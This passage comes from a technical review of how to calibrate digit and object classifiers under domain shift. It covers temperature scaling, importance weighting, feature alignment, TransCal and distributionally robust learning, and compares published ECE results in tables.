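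The digit test uses four domains: MNIST, SVHN, MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured photographic backgrounds) and SYN (computer-generated digits). Choi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three of them, fitted each calibrator on held-out images from the same three, and measured the ECE on the fourth.

| Calibrator | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 23.6% | 18.1% | 6.8% |
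| Source-fitted temperature | 1.1% | 21.2% | 16.6% | 5.4% |
| Temperature from noisy images | 7.9% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| Cluster temperatures | 1.1% | 21.1% | 16.4% | 5.3% |
| Temperature predicted by regression (Yu and colleagues) | 1.2% | 20.7% | 16.6% | 4.9% |
| Style and content penalties | 2.1% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Target-fitted temperature | 1.5% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 4.6% |

On SVHN, the cluster and regression methods were hardly better than a single temperature fitted on the source, which matches what Choi and colleagues say about large shifts. The noise method, also one of the earlier ones, had the lowest calibration error, lower even than the temperature fitted on the target. This is possible because that temperature minimises the log-likelihood loss, not the ECE.

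The low error with noise may be partly a coincidence, because accuracy on SVHN and MNIST-M is close to the average of about 55% that the noise levels produce. *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that an ordinary network trained on the other three domains was right on 61.7% of the SVHN images and 58.8% of the MNIST-M images. The same network was right on 78.6% of the SYN images and 95.8% of the MNIST images, and in the test by Choi and colleagues noise increased the ECE on both. A classifier trained on MNIST alone is right on only about 30% of SVHN images, so noise may lower its confidence too little.

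The cluster and regression methods were also at a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues fitted the temperatures for these methods on domains the network had trained on, where it presumably made few mistakes, whereas Gong and colleagues calibrate on domains kept out of training. Choi and colleagues also tried separate domains on PACS, training on one and calibrating on two others. The ECE was 12.1% with their style and content penalties and between 13.0% and 13.8% with the cluster and regression methods. When they trained and calibrated on the same three domains, the figures were 4.3% and about 9%. Much of the penalties' advantage therefore depends on calibrating on the training domains.

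The SVHN test is easier than a shift from MNIST alone because the source data already include colour, varied fonts and photographic backgrounds, and the ResNet-18 was pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Its uncalibrated ECE was 18.1%, compared with 59.96% for the MNIST classifier of Park and colleagues. Gong and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and the two papers led by Tomani do not test on digits, so none of these experiments measures the shift from MNIST alone to SVHN.

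### Eight tasks with realistic shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, combining ten calibrators with five training losses. The shifts included animal photographs from camera traps in new places, chest X-rays from other hospitals, and drawings given to a classifier trained on photographs. Calibrators fitted on data that included textures were the most reliable under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical images, which look nothing like textures. Among these calibrators, the type made no significant difference, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

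The textures often increased calibration error on source images, sometimes substantially. The best number of textures varied between datasets. One texture for every ten calibration images was a good compromise for most calibrators and datasets, meaning no other number improved calibration on both the source and the shifted images.

Training can also reduce overconfidence before any calibrator is fitted. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which moves a small part of each label's probability to the other classes, with a reward for spread-out predictions. Without a calibrator, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary training.

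Label smoothing directly limits the saturation that keeps confidence high on SVHN. The experiments included no digits, but at the same smoothing strength, a digit classifier's training targets would be 95.5% for the true digit and 0.5% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 5.3, so training no longer pushes the margin beyond that value. If a shift halved that margin, confidence would fall to 61%. However, an unfamiliar image can still produce a larger margin than the training images do.

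For a single classifier, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a network pretrained on a very large collection of images and calibrating it on a set that includes textures. For ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks, they recommend fitting each network's temperature on ordinary source images before averaging, because textures often made ensembles worse on both source and shifted images. Averaging already lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree, so the further reduction from textures may be too much.

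## Importance weighting and feature alignment

Unlabelled target images are often easy to collect, so a user with an MNIST classifier may have thousands of street photographs but no labels for them. Importance weighting uses such images to decide how much each labelled source image should count when fitting the temperature. The method is mathematically sound if the source distribution covers the target distribution, but MNIST has no images like the colour photographs in SVHN. Feature alignment is meant to create the missing overlap in the network's features.

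### Why a weighted source loss equals the target loss

Let $\ell(x, y)$ be the loss on image $x$ with label $y$ at some temperature. The best temperature for the target minimises the average loss over target images, which a user can't compute without their labels. But the average can be rewritten:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_t[\ell(X,Y)] &= \sum_{x,y} P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) \\
&= \sum_{x,y} P_t(x)\,P_s(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) \\
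&= \sum_{x,y} P_s(x)\,\frac{P_t(x)}{P_s(x)}\,P_s(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = E_s[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)]
\end{aligned}
$$

The last expression needs only source labels and the importance weights $w$. The second line assumes covariate shift, so the source's label probabilities can replace the target's. The third line divides by $P_s(x)$, so it requires support overlap. If the source lacks some kinds of target image, the weighted loss omits them. In principle, the weights can be used to detect this, because their average over the source equals the share of the target that the source covers, which is 1 with full overlap and 0 with none.

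In the earlier example, 10% of the source images and half of the target images were photographs, so each source photograph has a weight of 5 and each scan a weight of 0.56. Suppose the classifier is right on 99% of scans and 60% of photographs. Its accuracy is 95.1% on the source and 79.5% on the target. The weighted source accuracy is 0.9 × 0.56 × 99% + 0.1 × 5 × 60%, which is also 79.5%.

To fit a temperature, the user multiplies each image's loss by its weight. In the simple model with equal margins, the condition for the best temperature becomes

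$$\sum_i w_i\, m_i\,(\hat{q}_i - a_i) = 0$$

with $m_i$, $\hat{q}_i$ and $a_i$ again standing for the margin, the scaled confidence and the correctness of image $i$. If every margin is 16, the unweighted temperature is 3.1 and the weighted one 4.5, because the photographs bring more mistakes into the balance. Weighting can only change the influence of mistakes that already exist. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out source images, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, whatever the weights.

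### Getting the weights from a second classifier

Nobody knows the densities $P_s$ and $P_t$ for images, but their ratio is easier to estimate. The usual method is to mix equal numbers of source and target images and train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell them apart. If $g(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes from the source, Bayes' theorem gives

$$g(x) = \frac{P_s(x)}{P_s(x) + P_t(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + w(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \frac{1}{g(x)} - 1$$

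An image that could equally well come from either domain has a weight of 1. If the domains have different numbers of images, the user also multiplies each weight by the number of source images divided by the number of target images. Training the discriminator requires no digit labels.

The weight is very sensitive to $g$ when $g$ is small. If the discriminator's output falls from 1% to 0.5%, the weight rises from 99 to 199. The discriminator's probabilities therefore have to be well calibrated, and Park and colleagues apply temperature scaling to the discriminator before applying it to the digit classifier. Pampari and Ermon warn that a discriminator trained on few images can overfit and become too confident, which makes the weights of source images too small.

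Park and colleagues also prove that the calibration error in the target is at most the sum of a weighted source loss and a penalty for errors in the discriminator. If no true weight exceeds $U$, the penalty is $(1+U)^4$ times the mean squared error of $g$. With a mean squared error of only 0.0001, the penalty is 0.13 for $U = 5$ but 677 for $U = 50$. The larger penalty is far above the largest possible value of the squared-error loss, so the bound is no longer useful.

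The weighted loss in the bound uses $w + \tfrac{1}{2}$ instead of $w$. The extra $\tfrac{1}{2}$ comes from the step that separates the error in the weights from the loss. This term keeps every source image in the fit, so when the estimated weights are all close to zero, the fitted temperature is close to the one obtained from unweighted source images.

### Effective sample size

Even exact weights cause trouble if a few of them are much larger than the rest. Pampari and Ermon describe this with a bound on the variance of the weighted loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any $\alpha \geq 1$,

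$$\text{Var}_s[w\ell] \;\leq\; d_{\alpha+1}(P_t \,\|\, P_s)\,\bigl(E_t[\ell]\bigr)^{1 - 1/\alpha} - \bigl(E_t[\ell]\bigr)^2$$

$$\text{where} \quad d_{\alpha+1}(P_t \,\|\, P_s) = \left[\sum_x \frac{P_t(x)^{\alpha+1}}{P_s(x)^{\alpha}}\right]^{1/\alpha}$$

The quantity $d$ is an exponential form of the Rényi divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. When the distributions are identical, $d$ equals 1. The log-likelihood loss has no upper limit, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it, but large weights increase its variance in the same way.

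The case $\alpha = 1$ is the easiest to interpret, because $d_2$ is then the average squared weight in the source. It determines the effective sample size, which for $n$ images is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{d_2}$$

The formula comes from setting the variance of a weighted average equal to that of an ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ values. If single values have variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$ and the ordinary average has variance $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. The table gives $n_{\text{eff}}$ for 10,000 source images when half of the target is photographs.

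| Photographs in the source | Weight of each photograph | $d_2$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 50 | 25 | 396 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 250 | 40 |

The situation is worse when the source covers only a small part of the target. Suppose that 9,990 of the 10,000 images have a weight of 0.001 and the other 10 have a weight of 50. The weights add up to about 510 and their squares to about 25,000, so the effective sample size is 510² / 25,000, or about 10. The average weight is only 0.05. If these weights are accurate, the source covers about 5% of the target, and the temperature will be fitted for that 5%.

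Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, use rejection sampling to turn a source sample into a smaller target sample. They keep each source image with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the example, this would keep about 10 of the 10,000 images, the same number as before. They use the method to build sets of labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability. They also distinguish a rate shift, in which a model trained on day and night images is used only at night, from a support shift, in which the new images lie outside the old range. A rate shift leaves enough overlap for the weights to work, but the shift from MNIST to SVHN is a support shift.

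Ten images are far too few to fit a temperature for an accurate classifier. Suppose the classifier makes 90 mistakes on the 10,000 images, all at a margin of 16, and the ten heavily weighted images are no harder than the rest. The table shows how the fitted temperature depends on how many of the ten it gets wrong.

| Mistakes among the ten | Chance | Fitted temperature | Target confidence, margin 4.35 |
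|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 1.5 | 68% |
| One | 8% | 3.6 | 27% |
| Two | 0.3% | 4.4 | 23% |

Without weights, the temperature would be 2.3 and the target confidence 42%. Weighting would therefore usually correct too little, and occasionally too much, even though it is meant to adapt the temperature to the target.

### Handwriting and photographs

An MNIST digit is a light shape on a black background, with a black margin around it. Street photographs converted to grey almost never have a uniformly black margin, so a discriminator can separate the two collections from a few border pixels, without using the digits. It would assign nearly every MNIST image to the source with a probability close to 100%, giving those images weights close to zero. These weights would be correct, because MNIST images practically never occur among the SVHN photographs.

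A discriminator trained on raw pixels would also partly separate MNIST from USPS, because the enlarged USPS images are blurred. Both studies of importance weighting on digits therefore train the discriminator on a network's internal features. These features mostly keep what matters for recognising digits, so two handwritten 7s may have similar features even if one is blurred. For SVHN, the features may still contain information about the photographic background.

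### Tests with known weights

Pampari and Ermon first tested weighting under nearly ideal conditions. They took two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs at a time and mixed them in different proportions for the source and the target, so they could calculate the exact weights. If a class makes up a fifth of the source and four fifths of the target, each of its images has a weight of 4, and each image of the other class has a weight of 0.25. The table shows the ECE of a LeNet-5 on the target.

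| Source mix | Target mix | Uncalibrated | Source-fitted temperature | Weighted temperature | Target-fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 4:1 | 13.4% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 2:5 | 3:4 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5:1 | 1:3 | 14.2% | 14.4% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 2:3 | 5:1 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Calibrating with importance weights worked almost as well as calibrating with labelled target images. Exact weights also fixed the isotonic regression that had failed on the two-dimensional points. As the target mix moved further from the source mix of 8:1, the source-fitted temperature did increasingly worse than the target-fitted one, while the weighted temperature continued to do about as well as the target-fitted one.

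Two further tests exposed the method's weaknesses. With a small enough calibration set, weighting could do worse than ignoring the shift. When Pampari and Ermon added random noise to the correct weights, the calibrated network's ECE rose with the amount of noise until it exceeded the uncalibrated network's. All these tests have full support overlap, since both classes occur in both domains. They confirm that the identity works when its conditions hold, but they provide little evidence about SVHN, where the overlap is missing.

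### Estimated weights on digits

Pampari and Ermon then used estimated weights for USPS and MNIST. Their LeNet-5 networks had already gone through feature alignment, and the discriminator used the aligned features.

| Calibrator | USPS to MNIST | MNIST to USPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 20.6% |
| Source-fitted temperature | 15.4% | 19.6% |
| Weighted temperature | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Target-fitted temperature | 14.0% | 4.2% |
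| Source-fitted Platt scaling | 13.4% | 25.8% |
| Weighted Platt scaling | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Target-fitted Platt scaling | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Weighting lowered the ECE in all four comparisons. The most striking improvement was for Platt scaling from MNIST to USPS, because the source-fitted version had made calibration worse. From USPS to MNIST, the weighted temperature even gave a lower ECE than the target-fitted one, which was fitted by log-likelihood rather than ECE.

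Park and colleagues tested weighting without alignment, and their results are much less even. The mean confidences follow from the calibration errors, as before.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, source-fitted | ECE, weighted | Mean confidence, source-fitted | Mean confidence, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.18% | 0.27% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | USPS | 12.16% | 15.92 ± 1.38% | 89.1% | 93.3% |
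| SVHN | MNIST | 28.63% | 26.08 ± 0.46% | 94.5% | 91.9% |
| USPS | MNIST | 36.89% | 7.68 ± 1.80% | 89.5% | 59.8% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 10.28% | 25.47 ± 8.98% | 39.6% | 55.0% |

In the shift from USPS to MNIST, importance weighting removed almost four fifths of the calibration error left by ordinary temperature scaling. The method suits this shift because MNIST digits are more varied than USPS digits. The unusual USPS digits are the ones most like MNIST, so they get large weights. A classifier is also more likely to get these digits wrong, and its mistakes raise the fitted temperature.

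In the opposite direction, weighting raised mean confidence and made calibration worse. The source is now the more varied dataset, so the large weights probably go to fairly ordinary MNIST digits, which the model classifies correctly. This result conflicts with that of Pampari and Ermon, who found that weighting improved calibration in the same direction, but their features were already aligned.

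On SVHN, the ECE with importance weighting was more than double that of ordinary temperature scaling. The standard deviation of almost 9 points comes only from the calibration procedure, because all ten runs used the same classifier and images. Park and colleagues attribute the variation to the discriminator, whose importance weights varied drastically between runs. They plotted these weights for the version of their method with feature alignment, and most MNIST images still had weights near zero on the shift to SVHN. With so few relevant images, errors in their weights do not average out. The weights for USPS varied even more between runs, but many images contributed, and the ECE was steadier.

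The rise in mean confidence from 39.6% to 55.0% fits the example of the ten images, in which weighting usually lowers the temperature. But the extra half in the weights should have prevented most of the damage. In that example, it would raise the effective sample size to about 1,080, and one mistake among the ten would change the temperature only from 2.3 to 2.6. So some of the estimated weights were probably much larger than 50.

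Weighting barely changed the temperatures for Office-31 when the target was Amazon. The ECE fell from 66.21% to 65.89% with DSLR as the source and from 54.59% to 54.20% with webcam as the source. This would be expected if the classifiers made no mistakes on the held-out source images. Pampari and Ermon found a much larger effect from webcam to Amazon, where a weighted temperature lowered the ECE from 13.6% to 3.9%, but from Amazon to webcam it raised the ECE from 4.5% to 8.1%. They suggest that the discriminator overfitted because Amazon has far more images than the other two collections.

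### Making the features overlap

If the source and target images do not overlap, training may be able to create overlap in their features. Park and colleagues keep the early layers of the digit classifier and train three new parts on top of them. A feature map transforms the classifier's features, a predictor classifies digits from the transformed features, and a discriminator predicts which domain those features come from. The feature map is trained to let the predictor classify source digits correctly and to make the discriminator fail. This is adversarial training, because the feature map and the discriminator have opposing objectives.

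If the discriminator does no better than chance, then $g = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and every weight is 1, so the effective sample size is the full number of source images. In practice, training the feature map against the discriminator can become unstable, so Park and colleagues stop training the feature map when the discriminator becomes too confident. They then freeze the feature map, retrain the discriminator to get better weights, and fit the temperature on labelled source images. The table gives the results with and without those weights.

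| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, alignment alone | ECE, alignment and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.24 ± 0.04% | 0.21 ± 0.02% |
| MNIST | USPS | 11.47 ± 1.36% | 10.85 ± 1.45% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 23.37 ± 0.42% | 21.59 ± 5.40% |
| USPS | MNIST | 17.08 ± 1.01% | 10.58 ± 4.67% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 3.90 ± 1.96% | 8.57 ± 5.60% |

Alignment alone gave a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling on all four shifts. Its 3.90% on SVHN is the lowest ECE in the study for that target. Adding weights increased the standard deviation on every shift and more than doubled it on three.

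The weights also improve the average on some shifts but not others. From USPS to MNIST, they reduced the ECE by 6.5 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. Alignment evidently left a difference between the domains that the weights could correct, and the two handwritten collections overlap enough to estimate it. Weighting without alignment did even better on this shift. Park and colleagues think the shift may be too small to need alignment, and that better training settings could improve the alignment.

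The small gains from MNIST to USPS and from SVHN to MNIST are within the variation between runs. From MNIST to SVHN, weighting made the average worse by 4.7 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. The case for weighting on SVHN is weak whether or not alignment has worked. If it has, the correct weights are all close to 1 and estimating them only adds noise. If it hasn't, most of the weights are near zero and the fit depends on a few images.

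### Do aligned features match the right digits?

When the identity is applied to features, its first condition requires the label probabilities to be the same in both domains for any given features, not just for any given image. A discriminator isn't trained on digit labels, so it can't enforce this. If the feature map placed every photographed 4 among the handwritten 1s and every photographed 1 among the handwritten 4s, the two collections of features could still overlap perfectly, but the network would misread both digits with high confidence.

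When digit frequencies differ between domains, even perfect feature alignment causes some classification errors. About 16% of the USPS training images are zeros, compared with about 10% in MNIST. If alignment were perfect, the network would predict zero equally often in both domains. A network that classified every USPS image correctly would therefore misclassify at least 6% of the MNIST images as zeros.

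In *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024) measured how often alignment matches the right digits. They trained a classifier on the source and froze it, then trained a separate network to turn target images into features that a discriminator could not distinguish from source features. The table gives accuracy on the target images.

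| Source | Target | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | USPS | 43.1% | 68.9% |
| USPS | MNIST | 57.3% | 76.6% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| SVHN | USPS | 59.7% | 60.6% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 23.7% | 32.9% |
| USPS | SVHN | 25.7% | 25.4% |

Alignment helped most between the two handwritten collections. With SVHN as the target, the network still misclassified at least two thirds of the images after alignment. A two-dimensional map of the features showed clear clusters for the MNIST digits but none for the SVHN digits. After alignment from MNIST to SVHN, the network predicted 1 more often than any other digit. Training ran for 150 passes through the data on all six pairs, and Choi, Rodriguez and Young suspect that SVHN needed more.

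The classifier in this experiment was wrong on 1.2% of the MNIST test images. If its MNIST and SVHN features had been perfectly aligned, every weight would have been 1, and the weighted source error would still have been 1.2%. The actual error on SVHN was 67%. With perfectly overlapping features, importance weighting can therefore give a stable estimate that is badly wrong.

Park and colleagues' ECE of 3.90% on SVHN is partly due to how they score the method. They recalibrate a given classifier, so the predicted digits always come from the original network and accuracy stays at 29.6%. The confidence is the probability that the aligned network gives to the predicted digit, even when the aligned network would predict a different one. On SVHN this probability averages 30.8%. If the two networks often disagree, the average falls whether or not the aligned network is right, and it can fall too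 far. From DSLR to Amazon, alignment alone left an ECE of 21.39% but a one-sided ECE of only 2.53%, so most of the error was underconfidence. The average probability was about 14%, against an accuracy of 30%.

The aligned network thus serves as a check on the original prediction. If a user adopts its predictions as well as its features, the confidence is instead the probability it gives its own first choice, which is at least as high as the probability it gives the original digit.

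### Higher accuracy, worse calibration

Studies that score aligned networks on their own predictions find high calibration errors. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) compared several alignment methods with ordinary training on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of object in four styles. As the methods became more accurate on the target, their ECE tended to rise. Higher accuracy lowers the largest possible gap between confidence and accuracy, so confidence must have risen faster than accuracy. A plausible reason is that alignment moves target features into regions where source images have large margins, which makes the network confident even about images whose features have moved into the wrong class's region.

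Calibration error after alignment differs greatly between studies. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on art and tested it on clip art, using CDAN, an alignment method that gives the discriminator the network's predictions as well as its features. They measured an accuracy of 49.4% and an uncalibrated ECE of 40.2%. Pampari and Ermon measured an ECE of 11.4% with the same kind of network, method and pair of domains. Training details apparently matter as much here as they do on SVHN. The network that Pampari and Ermon aligned from MNIST to USPS digits reached an accuracy of 70% and still had an ECE of 20.6%.

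Wang and colleagues also applied the weighting method of Park and colleagues to aligned networks. Over nine pairs of Office-Home styles, the method's average ECE was 19.8%, compared with 16.8% for an ordinary temperature fitted on source data and 26.8% without calibration. Weighting therefore did not reliably improve on the ordinary temperature when the scores concerned the aligned network's own predictions.

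### TransCal

Wang and colleagues propose TransCal to make the weighted fit more stable. It chooses the temperature that minimises a weighted ECE on the source data, with two changes to the usual weighting.

The first change replaces each weight $w$ with $w^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the weights are unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ they are all equal, so the method ignores the shift. In the example with ten large weights, $\lambda = 0.5$ reduces a weight of 50 to 7.1, raises a weight of 0.001 to 0.03, and increases the effective sample size from about 10 to about 290. Wang and colleagues call this bias reduction because their bound on the effect of discriminator errors, like that of Park and colleagues, grows with the fourth power of the largest weight. But if the weights were exact, any $\lambda$ below 1 would introduce a bias.

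TransCal chooses the exponent $\lambda$ and the temperature together by minimising the estimated calibration error, so the user doesn't have to guess $\lambda$. However, the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest estimate may not give the most accurate one.

The second change reduces variance with control variates, a standard technique in simulation. Suppose that $u$ is a noisy estimate and $t$ is another quantity from the same sample, with a known mean $\tau$. The corrected estimate is

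$$u^* = u + \eta\,(t - \tau), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\text{Cov}(u, t)}{\text{Var}(t)}$$

If $t$ is too high in this sample, and $u$ tends to be high when $t is, the formula lowers $u$. This multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $t$ and $u$, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance. TransCal uses the weights as the first control variate, since their mean should be 1. It then uses the correctness of the source predictions, whose mean should equal the confidence of a calibrated source model.

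Both changes are meant to reduce the effect of noisy weights. Neither can supply target images that the source lacks, and the first control variate assumes that the source covers the whole target. If it covers only 5%, the correct weights average 0.05, and correcting the estimate as though they should average 1 makes it less accurate.

On the nine Office-Home pairs, TransCal had an average ECE of 13.5%, compared with 6.2% for a temperature fitted to the target data. Removing the exponent raised TransCal's average to 14.5%, and removing the control variates raised it to 18.6%, so the control variates, which reduce variance, contributed more. The largest improvement was on a shift from computer-generated to real images, where one aligned network had an ECE of 23.2% with an ordinary source-fitted temperature and 7.8% with TransCal.

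Dong and colleagues tested TransCal on digits, again with two collections as the source.

| Target | Network | Uncalibrated | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 27.3 ± 2.6% | 26.9 ± 1.2% |
| MNIST | DenseNet40 | 23.4 ± 1.8% | 19.8 ± 1.0% |
| USPS | LeNet-5 | 22.9 ± 1.5% | 21.8 ± 1.3% |
| USPS | ResNet20 | 9.1 ± 0.7% | 8.4 ± 0.5% |
| USPS | DenseNet40 | 15.7 ± 0.8% | 12.1 ± 1.0% |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 61.9 ± 6.2% | 63.7 ± 4.9% |
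| SVHN | ResNet20 | 68.2 ± 6.4% | 59.4 ± 4.6% |
| SVHN | DenseNet40 | 80.8 ± 6.3% | 72.9 ± 5.1% |

On SVHN, the improvements of 8.8 points for ResNet20 and 7.9 for DenseNet40 are about three standard errors, so they are probably real. The change for LeNet-5 is within the noise. Even the best of the three networks had an ECE of almost 60%.

The simplest explanation is missing overlap, since MNIST and USPS contain no photographs that could receive large weights. Wang and colleagues also designed TransCal for networks with aligned features. If Dong and colleagues applied it to the networks they had trained in the ordinary way, the source and target features given to the discriminator overlapped even less.

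Dong and colleagues question whether importance weighting should be used to make the whole source distribution resemble the target, since their consistency condition requires only equal accuracy at each confidence level. They also note that the weights are unreliable when they are large or unbounded.

### Weights without an upper limit

Recent theory has relaxed the assumption that the weights have a known maximum. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of the two domains:

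$$\phi(x) = \frac{P_t(x)}{(1-\alpha)P_s(x) + \alpha P_t(x)} = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\, w(x) + 1 - \alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the target's share of the mixture. The relative ratio cannot exceed $1/\alpha$ because the target is part of the mixture. This bound makes the ratio easier to estimate. The second step caps the estimate just below $1/\alpha$, and the third converts it back to an importance weight with $w = (1-\alpha)\phi/(1-\alpha\phi)$.

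The cut-off is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors in large weights. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of 50 corresponds to a relative ratio of 1.961. If the estimated ratio is 0.01 too low, the recovered weight is about 40, and if it is 0.01 too high, the weight is about 67. Liu and colleagues let the cut-off rise with the number of unlabelled images and prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones.

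Unbounded importance weights can be harmless. In one example, the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density $-\log x$. The weight goes to infinity as $x$ approaches zero, but the average squared weight is only 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual sample size. The source covers every part of the target, and the largest weights are rare.

The guarantees require a lot of unlabelled data. In the least smooth case the theory covers, the number of unlabelled examples from each domain must grow as the square of the number of labelled ones to reach a nearly optimal rate in all the settings considered. For 10,000 labelled images, that suggests on the order of 100 million unlabelled ones, though the theory gives growth rates and not exact numbers. It also concerns regression with squared error, not the calibration of classifiers.

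More importantly for SVHN, the ratio must exist and its average square over the source must be finite, though the ratio itself may be unbounded. If MNIST and street photographs have no possible images in common, the relative ratio is 0 for every MNIST image and $1/\alpha$ for every photograph, so a perfect estimator would give every labelled image a weight of zero. Liu and colleagues also discuss a 2026 method by Zheng and colleagues that estimates the logarithm of the ratio, but its theory requires every weight to stay above some positive minimum, which rules out this case as well. Better estimates of the ratio can't make labelled handwriting represent unlabelled photographs, though they could help between USPS and MNIST, or let a classifier lower its confidence on unfamiliar images at prediction time.

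## Four ways to use unlabelled target images

Importance weighting uses the target images only to weight the source images, so it can do little when no source image resembles the target. Four other methods use the target images differently. Distributionally robust learning uses the density ratio between source and target to make its predictions, and PseudoCal fits a temperature to mixtures of target images. The expectation consistency loss uses target images in training, and accuracy matching uses them to estimate how low the confidence should be.

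Dong and colleagues tested the first three methods on digits, again merging the two other collections into the source. These are the methods' mean ECEs over ten runs.

| Target | Network | Uncalibrated | Distributionally robust learning | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 27.3% | 22.3% | 9.08% | 8.52% |
| MNIST | DenseNet40 | 23.4% | 14.8% | 9.72% | 9.15% |
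| USPS | LeNet-5 | 22.9% | 15.5% | 8.92% | 8.12% |
| USPS | ResNet20 | 9.14% | 7.99% | 5.01% | 5.25% |
| USPS | DenseNet40 | 15.7% | 7.92% | 5.34% | 4.96% |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 23.7% | 52.4% | 21.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet20 | 68.2% | 40.1% | 48.2% | 36.8% |
| SVHN | DenseNet40 | 80.8% | 42.0% | 64.7% | 38.4% |

The standard deviations range from 1.5 to 6.4 points on SVHN and stay below 3 points on the other two targets.

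### A separate temperature for each image

*Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020; not the group that proposed TransCal) trains a classifier to make less confident predictions on images that are rare in the source. The method needs labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

The target labels are unknown, so the method is designed for the worst case. A predictor gives each target image a vector of probabilities, and an adversary picks the label probabilities that make the predictor's log-likelihood loss as large as possible. The source labels limit the adversary's choice. For each digit, the features of the source images, weighted by the adversary's probabilities for that digit, must have the same sum as the features of the source images with that label.

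The solution of this game is the most uncertain prediction on the target that still satisfies the source constraints. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $\theta_k$ for the multipliers that enforce the constraint for digit $k$. Setting the derivative of the constrained entropy to zero gives

$$P_t(x)\,(-\log p_k - 1) + P_s(x)\,\theta_k \cdot \phi(x) = \kappa(x)$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the same for all ten digits. Dividing by $P_t(x)$ and solving for $p_k$ gives the prediction rule of Wang and colleagues:

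$$p_k \propto \exp\left(\frac{P_s(x)}{P_t(x)}\, \theta_k \cdot \phi(x)\right)$$

An ordinary network has the logits $\theta_k \cdot \phi(x)$, so the rule is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image, equal to the importance weight $w(x) = P_t(x)/P_s(x)$. An image five times as likely in the target as in the source gets a temperature of 5. An image that never occurs in the source gets an infinite temperature and a confidence of 10%.

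This use of the ratio avoids the main weakness of importance weighting. The gradient of the average target loss with respect to $\theta_k$ is

$$E_t\left[\frac{P_s(X)}{P_t(X)}\,(p_k - g_k)\,\phi(X)\right] = E_s\bigl[(p_k - g_k)\,\phi(X)\bigr]$$

where $g_k$ is the true probability of digit $k$. The ratio in the prediction cancels the change from target to source, so every source image counts equally and a few large weights can't dominate the fit. The step does assume covariate shift, because the source labels have to stand in for $g_k$.

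In practice, a discriminator estimates the ratio. Wang and colleagues train it together with the classifier, using gradients from both the classification loss and the discriminator's own task. They report that the ratios mostly lie between 0.1 and 10, but warn that these are not guaranteed to be true density ratios. They also add a regulariser with a strength $r$ between 0 and 1. At test time, it only divides all the logits by a further $1 + r$.

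Because the network is trained jointly with the ratio, it can offset a low ratio on some source images by giving them larger logits, so the ratio doesn't act simply as a temperature for each image. Confidence stays lower only on images that look less like the source than training images with similar features do. This may explain why the method lowered LeNet-5's ECE by only 5 points on MNIST and 7 on USPS, since the merged source contained other handwriting in both cases.

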